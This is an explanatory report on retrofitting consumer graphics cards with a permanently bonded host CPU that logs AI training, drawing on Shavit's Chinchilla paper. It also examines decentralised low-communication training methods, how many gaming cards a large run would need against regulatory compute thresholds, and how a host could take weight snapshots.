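# Retrofitting Consumer Graphics Chips with a Permanently Attached Host CPU to Monitor AI Training

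## What is proposed, and where does the idea come from?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same few arithmetic operations on many numbers at once. Chip companies first designed GPUs to draw pictures on screens, but AI developers also use them to train neural networks, which need much the same arithmetic. They train the largest models on thousands of data-centre accelerators, such as the NVIDIA H100, which have very fast links to one another. People buy consumer GPUs, or cards, such as the NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090, for gaming computers. Researchers who propose ways for governments to check what AI chips are doing usually have the data-centre chips in mind. One short suggestion would extend the same kind of check to consumer cards.

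The proposal is to attach a second processor, a general-purpose CPU with its own security hardware, to a consumer graphics card so firmly that nobody can separate the two without disabling the card or leaving evidence. The CPU sends the card its work and keeps a log of what the card did that the owner can't forge. An inspector can later read the log and work out whether the card took part in a large AI training run, and whether the run broke any rules.

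*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023, Harvard University) proposes a system for verifying rules on the training of large AI models. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Two sentences of the paper suggest permanently attaching a host CPU to a chip. The first is in section 4, on what happens inside the chip. In Shavit's main design, the chip's own firmware keeps the log, and the chip must prove to outsiders which firmware it is running. He writes that a chip without the hardware for such a proof may need to be "permanently mated to a host CPU" that has it, and the CPU would then run the logging. The second sentence is in appendix A.2, on what to do if large-scale training moves to consumer chips. Shavit writes that "it may be possible to retrofit consumer chips" for similar monitoring, so long as "they can be detected", and gives the permanently mated CPU as an example.

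Shavit does not specify in either place what the bond consists of, who would fit it or what it would cost. These omissions are not a serious fault, because he presents the whole paper as a high-level design whose main product is a set of open problems. He also does not state that separation should disable the card or leave evidence. That requirement is an engineering interpretation of the word "permanently".

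### The card, its host and the link between them

A graphics card (GPU) relies on the computer's general-purpose processor, the host CPU, to prepare its work and hand it over. Groves, Daley and colleagues, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, name three sources of overhead in using a GPU this way: allocating memory on the card, transferring data to it, and launching the small program (a "kernel") that the card will run. CPUs are more flexible than GPUs. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that engineers design CPUs for arbitrary code with unpredictable instructions, and GPUs for fast execution of the same few operations on many pieces of data.

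The card also has its own memory, which the CPU's memory controller does not manage. During AI training this graphics memory holds, among other things, the numbers that make up the neural network. Data travel between card and host over PCIe, the standard slot connection in a PC. Shavit gives the RTX 4090's bandwidth to other chips as 64 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the H100, a ratio of about 14 to 1. (The lower figure matches a PCIe 4.0 slot with both directions added together, roughly 32 gigabytes a second each way.)

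That layout is presumably why Shavit chose the host CPU, though he doesn't say so. In an ordinary PC, the host already launches the card's work and sits at the other end of its main connection, so a trustworthy host can monitor those launches and the data crossing that connection. It can't automatically monitor what the card does with its own memory between those events.

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that controls how it operates. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that several components of one accelerator typically have their own firmware, and that a device with a feature called Secure Boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. This prevents the owner from simply replacing logging firmware with a version that doesn't log. But it also means that an outsider who wants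 to add logging probably needs the chip designer's help, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. A host CPU is a separate part that somebody other than the card's manufacturer could supply. This seems to be the main practical argument for putting the logger outside the card, though that is an inference.

### What happens in a training step

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which in a large model are billions of adjustable numbers. Training is the process of finding good values for them, one small adjustment at a time. The developer blog indepth.dev breaks a single step into four operations. The chip runs a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass). It calculates how the error, or loss, changes as the network's output changes. It works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed (backpropagation). Then it updates the weights. In the simplest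 version of the method the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of the step. Large training runs, in Shavit's description, repeat this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of chips.

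Using a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. So two copies of a chip's memory, taken a day apart, should hold different weights if the chip was training a model in between, and the same weights if it was only running one.

Training and inference also differ in how much data moves between chips. A large network doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into pieces, or shards, and put one on each chip. During training, the chips must constantly exchange large blocks of numbers. Inference needs far less bandwidth between chips, so Shavit concedes that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs. His system deals with the training stage and offers no defence against such copying and use.

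### Shavit's framework

Shavit describes a Prover, who owns chips and must show compliance with a rule, and a Verifier, who checks. The Prover might be a company and the Verifier its government, or both might be states. The rule could concern the total computation used to train a model, the training data (for example, no code for cyberattacks), or the finished model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. Shavit assumes the Prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, meaning it will cheat if it benefits from doing so, but only if it can still appear compliant.

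Road haulage has a similar arrangement. Lorries in the European Union carry a tachograph, a sealed device that records how long the driver has been at the wheel. The haulage firm is the Prover and the roadside inspector is the Verifier. The inspector need not take the firm's word, because the recorder signs its records with a secret key that the firm cannot read. The key and the fixed code around it are called the root of trust, because trust in everything else the recorder produces depends on them. The recorder could also sign a statement of exactly which software it is running, so that an inspector in another city could tell a genuine unit from a doctored one. This is called remote attestation. A mechanic can fit a recorder to an old lorry that lacks one, but it is little use if the firm can disconnect it from the gearbox for long trips, so the mechanic seals the two together. Similarly,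 the proposal permanently attaches a host CPU, called the mated host, to a consumer graphics chip to monitor AI training.

In a computer, the signed statement relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change at all. Gloria Z describes how the hardware hashes each piece of software as the machine starts up, adds each hash to a protected register, and then signs the register's value with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer fused into the chip. A remote party compares the signed value with the one it expects. She points out that without a chain of certificates leading back to the manufacturer, the signature shows only that some key signed the hash.

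Shavit's system uses this to collect evidence of what a chip was training. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies the weights out of memory and stores a hash of them, called a weight snapshot. A snapshot alone can't show what was trained, because it is a hash of one shard of an unknown network. The owner therefore has to keep a training transcript, $\mathbb{T} = \{\mathbb{M}, \mathbb{D}, \mathbb{W}\}$, where $\mathbb{M}$ is the settings and random seed, $\mathbb{D}$ is the training data in order, and $\mathbb{W}$ is the copies of the weights saved during training. For each snapshot found, the owner must produce a transcript of the training that led to it.

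Checking the transcript by repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the run itself. Shavit instead builds on Proof-of-Learning, in which the Verifier picks a few stretches of training between saved copies of the weights, re-runs them, and checks that the results approximately match the saved copies. To protect trade secrets, this would happen on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Researchers have already spoofed the original Proof-of-Learning checks, and Shavit needs a version that is harder to spoof, because his Prover knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake one than the original training cost. He leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. A mated host would not help solve it, and although the host can improve the snapshot, the snapshot is only as useful as the transcript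 check behind it.

Shavit also proposes inspection visits, because he accepts the common view among hardware security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, reading serial numbers and logs and looking for signs of tampering. They would need to examine only enough chips to catch at least one from each large training run.

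Sampling works only if the Verifier knows which chips exist, so the last part of the system is supply-chain tracking. It follows each chip from the factory and records its owner in a directory that is updated whenever the chip changes hands. Shavit thinks this is feasible for two reasons. Fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, and most data-centre accelerators go to data-centre operators, who are well placed to keep records and receive inspectors. Advanced consumer GPUs also come from a small number of factories, but the second reason mostly fails for them because most of their buyers are not data-centre operators.

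### A fallback that conflicts with the main design

In the abstract of his paper, Shavit promises that the system "does not curtail the use of consumer computing devices", and he repeats the promise in the introduction. One reason is that, when he wrote, the largest training runs effectively required data-centre accelerators, so monitoring only those chips would catch the training that mattered. He also has an ethical reason, which is that enforcing rules in all hardware would mean policing what individuals do on their own computers.

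The appendix considers what would happen if the factual reason stopped being true. Shavit cites early work suggesting that large-scale training on consumer chips is possible, though substantially slower and more expensive, and says that if "bad actors" could manage it, governments might need a different regulatory model. They could look for data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for undeclared nuclear facilities, or regulate the high-capacity network switches that many such chips would need to work together. The retrofit is a further fallback after these two options, and the ethical reason for leaving consumer devices alone would still apply to it.

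The retrofit contradicts the abstract if Shavit means every capable card in every home, but much less so if he means only cards that someone has gathered into a large cluster and an authority has found. The narrower reading seems better supported, because the sentence directly follows the passage about spotting data centres and starts with the condition about detection, but Shavit doesn't settle the question.

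The narrower reading is also odd, because an authority that has found a secret hall of cards and wants to stop it could just switch it off. A retrofit makes more sense for an owner, such as an animation studio or a university, who has legitimate uses for the cards and wants to keep running them under inspection. That would fit the framework as a whole, which Shavit calls non-coercive because it depends on the Prover's continuing participation and consent. It fits less well with the bad actors who were the reason for considering consumer chips.

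He is also less optimistic about retrofitting in the section on limitations, where he warns that hundreds of thousands of data-centre accelerators had already been sold, many without the necessary security features, and that these might be impossible to retrofit or even to find. Consumer cards should be harder both to retrofit and to find, because they are spread among many more owners. This leaves considerable doubt about his claim that "it may be possible".

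### Logging, limiting and locating

People can mean quite different things by "hardware controls" on AI chips. Shavit proposes using the mated host only for logging. It would record what the chip did without restricting it, and any consequences would come later, after an inspection.

Limiting means that the hardware refuses certain work or slows it down. Shavit mentions that NVIDIA has done this on consumer cards, using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining. A recent forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that GPUs refuse to load any AI model without a safety certificate, much like the certificates that websites present to browsers. Other researchers have suggested that the chip halt after a set number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, the usual measure of a training run's computation). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026)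 sorts twenty such mechanisms into monitoring, which detects what a chip is doing, verification, which proves that a claim about it is true, and enforcement, which constrains or penalises. The mated host that Shavit describes does monitoring, and its attestation hardware adds some verification.

Locating a chip means establishing where it is, or at least who has it. The closest equivalent in Shavit's system is the directory of owners. The retrofit does not locate chips, and someone has to find a card before they can attach a host to it.

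Petrie and Aarne observe that monitoring software on an ordinary host CPU can produce evidence of how a chip was used but can't prevent misuse, because the owner can run other software. A permanent bond might change that. If a card works only through the host it is bonded to, whoever controls the host's software could make it block work as well as record it. Shavit does not propose this, and it is an inference from the arrangement, but an owner deciding whether to accept a retrofit would be right to ask about it.

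### What later work has added

Searches found no full design or prototype of the consumer retrofit. This doesn't prove that none exists, but the related work consistently leans towards data centres.

Petrie and Aarne come closest to proposing this. Their "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, combine a small processor that monitors an accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules with an enclosure that protects both from tampering. They consider adding this to existing chips as well as building it into new ones, which they estimate would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier. An added processor could measure the chip from outside, as one power-measuring prototype does, plug into a spare PCIe slot, or replace the network controller. They warn that an attacker may find it easier to separate a retrofitted part from the accelerator than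 an integrated one, and suggest a retrofitted enclosure as the remedy. The companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), proposes specialised seals and camera systems to make accelerators already in use tamper-evident. It is reasonable to ask a data centre to install cameras, but not someone with a graphics card in their bedroom. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), existing anti-tampering techniques have also not been tested extensively on high-performance AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts and have to shed the heat through any enclosure.

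Some researchers have tried to avoid trusting a processor at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes passive splitters on a cluster's optical fibres that would copy its traffic, and estimates that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months to build. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps by default. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a GPU to tell training from permitted work. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory*, by contrast, proposes a chiplet underneath an accelerator's memory stacks that could take snapshots directly. The chiplet would have to be installed at manufacture.

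Pairing a GPU with a protected host is now ordinary. NVIDIA sells a "confidential computing" mode that shields the work on some data-centre GPUs from the machine's operator. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), this mode requires a matching trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU. A TEE is a part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including its owner's software. The customer decides how long the pairing lasts. Shavit's version would make it permanent and, unlike NVIDIA's, does not assume that the GPU has security features of its own.

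Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, call that combination a "trusted host, untrusted GPU", meaning that the host is tamper-resistant or locked to approved software and the card is not. It is one of four situations they list, which differ in which parts an outside party can trust. They expect that such a host could roughly estimate how busy the card is by giving it test computations and timing the answers. Their own measurements focus on the harder situation in which neither part can be trusted. A rough estimate of activity also provides much less information than Shavit's snapshots, which have to capture the actual weights.

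## Can consumer chips train models large enough to matter?

The retrofit is worthwhile only if someone could train a worrying model on consumer cards. In 2023, Shavit treated this as a future possibility. Since then, several groups have trained language models over ordinary internet connections, including one with 72 billion parameters (weights). But data-centre accelerators did nearly all the computing in the larger runs, while home graphics cards have so far contributed to much smaller ones.

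### Why developers use data-centre chips

A gaming card does arithmetic quickly, but it is poorly equipped for the constant exchange of data between chips that training requires. These exchanges happen several times a second, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Adding GPUs to a run makes the problem worse because more data has to move every second, both between GPUs and inside each one, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

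Both kinds of link doubled in speed in the generation after the two chips Shavit compared, so the ratio stayed at about 14 to 1. In the table below, the link speeds of the two older chips come from Shavit, the other specifications are those NVIDIA published, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Chip | Memory | Link to other chips | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Rated power | Trillion FLOP/s per watt |
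|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (consumer) | 24 GB | 64 GB/s | 165 | 450 W | 0.37 |
| RTX 5090 (consumer) | 32 GB | 128 GB/s | 210 | 575 W | 0.36 |
| H100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 900 GB/s | 989 | 700 W | 1.4 |
| B200 (data centre) | 180 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 2,250 | 1,000 W | 2.3 |

Memory may be the more awkward limit. A chip that trains a model has to hold much more than the weights. By a common rule of thumb, each parameter takes about 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages kept by the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). An RTX 5090 can therefore ordinarily train a model of about 2 billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.15 terabytes, or the memory of 36 such cards or seven B200s, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Software can ease this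 limit somewhat. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) presents a program for training models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on commodity GPUs, using lower-precision numbers and other optimisations to cope with small memories and slow communication.

The gap in energy efficiency between consumer and data-center chips has widened. The RTX 5090 does no more arithmetic per watt than the 4090 did, while the B200 does about six times as much as either. That difference is probably enough to make a company that pays for electricity and cooling year after year choose data-center chips.

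NVIDIA also discourages the use of gaming cards in data centres by contract. Since 2017, its GeForce driver licence has prohibited such use, except for blockchain processing. This gives cloud companies a good reason to buy other chips, but it would do little to deter someone already hiding a training run from a government.

### Training with little communication

In conventional data-parallel training, every worker (a chip, or a group of chips in one place) holds a copy of the model. At every step, each worker calculates a gradient on its own batch of data and averages it with the other workers' gradients. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, on a typical home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years.

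Low-communication methods let workers train independently for a while before they synchronize. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, traces them to local SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (the simple update rule given earlier) that Stich introduced in 2019. Each worker takes $H$ steps on its own copy of the model, then all of them average their weights and continue from the average, so they communicate once instead of $H$ times.

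DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, came from Google DeepMind in 2023 and changes what happens at the meeting point. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, gives the procedure. Suppose $M$ workers start from the same weights $w^{(t-H)}$. After $H$ ordinary "inner" steps, worker $m$ has weights $w_m^{(t)}$. It subtracts these from the starting weights, and the system averages the differences:

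$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( w^{(t-H)} - w_m^{(t)} \right), \qquad w^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left( w^{(t-H)}, \Delta^{(t)} \right)$$

The outer optimiser then treats the average difference $\Delta$ as a gradient and takes a single large "outer" step. If it simply subtracts $\Delta$, the result is plain weight averaging. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each outer step also moves partly in the direction of earlier ones, and the Google team reports that this greatly improves the model. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's inventors could run up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

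The workers can also send less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained the 72-billion-parameter model in *Covenant-72B* with SparseLoCo, a variant that divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, so a compressed block takes 64 × 14 bits. At full precision it would take 4,096 × 32 bits, or 146 times more. The worker adds whatever it left out to the next update, so small changes are mostly delayed rather than lost. Since the workers also took 30 steps between exchanges, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full-precision gradients at every step (arithmetic). In a much smaller experiment, *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) cut the traffic between two workers from 94 gigabytes under DiLoCo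 to 6.7, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 35.35 to 35.48.

Later versions reduce the time workers spend waiting. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges the model one fragment at a time while training continues, which lowers both the peak and the total demand on the connection. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, no longer requires workers to keep in step. A central program collects fragments from whichever workers are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the result. In the Google team's tests, a 5-billion-parameter model trained this way with simulated hardware failures averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 69.7 for conventional training under the same failure rate. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links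 of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. All of this ran on TPUs, Google's own data-centre chips, but a collection of gaming cards would need the same tolerance for slow and mismatched workers.

None of these steps solves the memory problem. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, point out that recent low-communication methods still train the entire model on each node. The main alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each card holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results, or activations, to the card with the next layers. The cards must then send data continually instead of at intervals. This is less of a problem for larger models because, as Epoch AI notes, widening a model increases computation with the square of the width but communication only in proportion to it.

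### The public runs

The Covenant-72B run is the best evidence that low-communication training works at large scale. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with suitable hardware join, and a blockchain-based scheme scored and rewarded contributions. At least 70 participants joined over the run, with about 17 contributing at a time on average. In each round they computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for about 70 seconds, on connections limited to 500 megabits a second down and 110 up.

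The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with 80.6 against 84.3. So the method can produce a competent model, but one about as good as conventional models from three years earlier. Two earlier models trained over the internet did badly on MMLU: INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, and Consilience, despite its 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2, about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

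"Suitable hardware", however, meant at least eight B200s per participant. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz estimates that such a machine rents for about $50 an hour in mid-2026 and says almost nobody can join at that price. Cruz has a competing product. His group at Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model across single GPUs in five American data centres, and made this practical by compressing the activations passed between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. The group stopped after about two days because of the cost, long before the model could have learned much. It used A100s, which are older data-centre chips, and lists consumer cards such as the 4090 and 5090 among its future steps.

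The company Pluralis has gone furthest with cards in people's homes. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet with more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, using software that Snewin describes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Pluralis' current system, Agora, splits the model so that no contributor has to hold all of it, and an RTX 4090 in someone's house may pass its results to an A100 in another region. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the runs combine consumer GPUs at home with machines rented from cloud providers. This mixture makes it hard to attribute much of the training to the home cards. During a 2026 run of an 8-billion-parameter model, the Pluralis dashboard showed that the company operated 92 per cent of the computing power and outside contributors supplied the other 8.

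The compute figures in the next table are calculated using the standard estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Chips not stated |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 8 B200s per participant |
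| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home cards and cloud machines |

Some announcements give larger parameter counts. The company 0G, which promotes the DiLoCoX framework, cites 107 billion, but in its own comparison with Covenant-72B it presents DiLoCoX as a general framework rather than a finished model.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, suits scattered hardware better. Most of the machines only have to run the model and return its attempts. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. If developers devote a growing share of their compute to this stage, consumer cards will be able to do more of the total work than the table suggests, although someone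 still has to train the original model first.

### How many cards would a large run take?

A rough count needs only division. If a run requires $C$ FLOPs in total, each card has peak speed $s$ and achieves a fraction $u$ of it, and the run lasts $T$ seconds, the number of cards is

$$N = \frac{C}{s \times u \times T}$$

If a card's peak speed $s$ is 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, its utilisation $u$ is 30 per cent and the training time $T$ is 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), one card does about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOPs therefore needs about 2,100 cards, a run of 10²⁵ needs about 21,000, and a run of 10²⁶ needs about 214,000.

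The assumed speed is reasonable for an RTX 5090, which NVIDIA rates at 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. With RTX 4090s, the smallest of the three runs would take about 2,600 cards. Some developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, which the 5090 handles about twice as fast, so they would need fewer cards. Doubling the training time would halve the number of cards.

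Thirty per cent utilisation looks optimistic for consumer hardware. The Orion run averaged 30.8 per cent, but on data-centre chips in data centres. Pluralis's dashboard showed 20.5 per cent for its mixed swarm, against a reference figure of 40 for a conventional cluster. At 20.5 per cent, the counts for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ go up to about 3,100 and 31,000. (The 94.5 per cent "compute utilization" that Lidin and colleagues report is a different quantity. It measures how much of the time the chips were computing, not how close they came to their peak speed.)

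Averaging also makes training less efficient, because copies that learn separately drift apart and the average of several good updates may not be a good update. Going from one worker to eight hurts DiLoCo as much as losing a third of the compute, so it needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. Epoch AI extrapolates, "naively", to a factor of 6 for 10,000 workers. Applying these two factors to the counts at 20.5 per cent gives very rough ranges of 5,000 to 19,000 cards for 10²⁴ FLOP and 47,000 to 190,000 for 10²⁵. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines whether techniques for merging separately trained models could reduce the interference between updates. Splitting the model across cards also reduces drift, because there are fewer separate copies, but the cards then spend more of their time waiting for one another.

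An owner who put all the cards in one building could connect them with a local network much faster than home broadband, and so should do better than an internet swarm. Electricity wouldn't be a barrier, because it would cost far less than the cards. At their rated power, 2,100 RTX 5090s draw about 1.2 megawatts, and 90 days of that costs around $260,000 at an assumed ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

### Far from the frontier, close to some thresholds

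Consumer cards are far from matching the compute of the leading AI companies. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs, most of them on data-centre chips, used about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. That implies up to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the frontier, or well over a million RTX 5090s by the simple formula. Epoch AI also found that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs have probably now passed 10²⁷ FLOP. Decentralised runs were growing faster, about twentyfold a year, but even if both trends held, they would need five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can amass enough hardware to do so this decade.

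The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is fixed, while, as Ansari notes, the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. One group of researchers has recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, the figure used in California's SB 53 and in the American executive order revoked in January 2025. A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring.

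Training Covenant-72B took almost half of 10²⁴ FLOPs on data-centre chips, and a few thousand gaming cards might reach the full 10²⁴. A consumer run of 10²⁵ is less plausible, though Epoch AI cites a precedent for that amount of computing. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough throughput to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 100 days. But its volunteers' computers could work on separate simulations, without the constant exchange of data that training requires. Writing about distributed hardware in general rather than gaming cards, Rahman concludes that developers could exceed all these thresholds without a large data centre, and that regulators should design their rules to detect this.

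Whether a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matters depends partly on training methods, which improve over time. LLaMA-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated as in the table of runs. Covenant-72B roughly matched its MMLU score with a little over half that compute. Lidin and colleagues suspect that the differences between the models' scores come mainly from the data and training recipes. If so, people training on gaming cards can make the same improvements. A government that chose 10²⁴ FLOP because of what such a model could do in 2025 may find that the same compute produces a more capable model a few years later.

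Shavit acknowledges that, because some chips are unmonitored, his system can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. By the estimates above, consumer cards alone would put that threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP for an owner with thousands or tens of thousands of them. A government that only cares about runs above 10²⁶ FLOP can probably leave gaming cards alone for now, but one that wants to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ would need the retrofit or some other way to monitor large collections of cards.

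## How would the host CPU record what the chip is doing?

Shavit wrote his logging procedure for a chip that keeps its own log. In that design, the host CPU only receives copies of the chip's memory and writes them to the owner's storage. In the retrofit, the host would have to do nearly everything: choose when to take a copy, obtain the memory contents, compute the hash and keep the record. A host CPU can do most of this without much trouble. Getting a true copy of the memory is harder, because the card was not designed to provide proof to an inspector.

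### The snapshot, step by step

Training updates the weights at every step, so at any moment a chip's memory holds the latest result of the run, or at least that chip's shard of it. Shavit's firmware captures the shard at random moments. At every clock cycle there is a tiny chance that the firmware raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the chip drop its current work. The chip freezes briefly and sends the host a copy of the memory regions that hold the weights, $\omega$. The firmware also computes a hash of those regions,

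$$h = \mathcal{H}(\omega)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a publicly agreed hash function, and puts $h$ where the owner can't change it. That can be memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and doesn't resume work until the server confirms receipt. Shavit suggests the on-chip option for data centres with no outside connection. A card in an office or a home could use the server, though it would then stop working if a snapshot fell due while the internet connection was down.

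The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could put a harmless set of weights in memory just before each snapshot. With the same small chance at every cycle, the time since the last snapshot gives no clue to the time of the next. If the chip takes $f$ snapshots a day on average, the probability of at least one in $T$ days is

$$1 - e^{-fT}$$

Shavit's worked examples use $f = 0.1$, or one snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, a card that trains for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one snapshot, and a card that trains for 90 days is almost certain to log one.

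The hash is typically 32 bytes long, and the Verifier can't work back from it to the weights, so the model stays secret. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, so when an inspector later asks what was in memory at that moment, the owner can only produce the original copy or refuse. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as auditors do with missing accounts.

However, the hash doesn't establish that the copied region held the weights, because different training programs put their weights in different places. Shavit suggests logging the regions that the owner says contain weights, together with the compiled program running on the chip, and checking the program against its source code later. He also describes a more invasive version, in which a trusted server examines and signs each program before the chip will run it, much as iPhones run only approved apps.

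### Which functions can move to the host

In a footnote, Shavit lists the features that his procedure assumes on the chip. For each of these features, and for the random timing, the table below gives an engineering judgement on whether a mated host could supply it instead. The judgements are inferences from how GPUs and hosts work, as Shavit doesn't divide the features between chip and host.

| Function | Could the host supply it? | Reason |
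|---|---|---|
| Run only approved logging software, and prove it | Yes | The host has its own security hardware |
| Prove that the card's firmware is genuine | No | The evidence has to come from the card |
| Block a return to older software that doesn't log | Yes, for its own software | A protected version counter is enough |
| Sign, authenticate and encrypt messages | Yes | The keys can stay in the host |
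| Choose a random moment | Yes | Many CPUs have a hardware random number generator |
| Interrupt the card's work | Only with the card's cooperation | The host can hold back new work, but the card controls work already under way |
| Read the card's memory | Only with the card's cooperation | The card's own circuits deliver the data |
| Hash the copy | Yes | A CPU does this more slowly than a GPU could |

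The first row depends on what the host can prove about itself to an outsider, which is a separate subject. The rows on interrupts and memory determine how good the snapshot is.

A training step usually consists of many short GPU programs, or kernels, that run one after another, so a host could normally pause the chip within a fraction of a second by holding back the next kernel. This is weaker than Shavit's interrupt because some time passes between the host's decision to copy the weights and the copy itself. Shavit has a similar worry about a variant in which a central server requests snapshots, since the owner might replace the weights before the signal reaches the chip. A mated host would need to hide its decision from the owner's software until the card had stopped.

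Shavit doesn't specify where the host sits, which also matters. The host could be the computer's main processor, running the owner's programs alongside a protected logger, or a small separate computer between the owner's PC and the card. A separate computer keeps the owner's software separate from the logger, but it has to relay everything the card sends or receives at full speed. Most of the relevant research assumes the host is the main processor.

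### What passes through the host

*Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) describes how a host and a GPU communicate. The driver, the software that operates the card, sets up two buffers. The host writes instructions for the card in a command buffer, and programs and data travel through a message buffer. The card can read and write the message buffer by direct memory access (DMA), meaning its copy engine moves the data without the CPU handling each piece. A typical job opens a session on the card, loads a kernel, copies data in, runs the kernel, copies the results out and closes the session.

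If the host logged all of this, its records would show which programs ran on the card, in what order and on how much data. They would also show the memory the card set aside, which should help to locate the weights. The memory record may be coarse, though, because PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, reserves GPU memory in large blocks and divides them up itself, so the information available to the driver doesn't show what each part contains.

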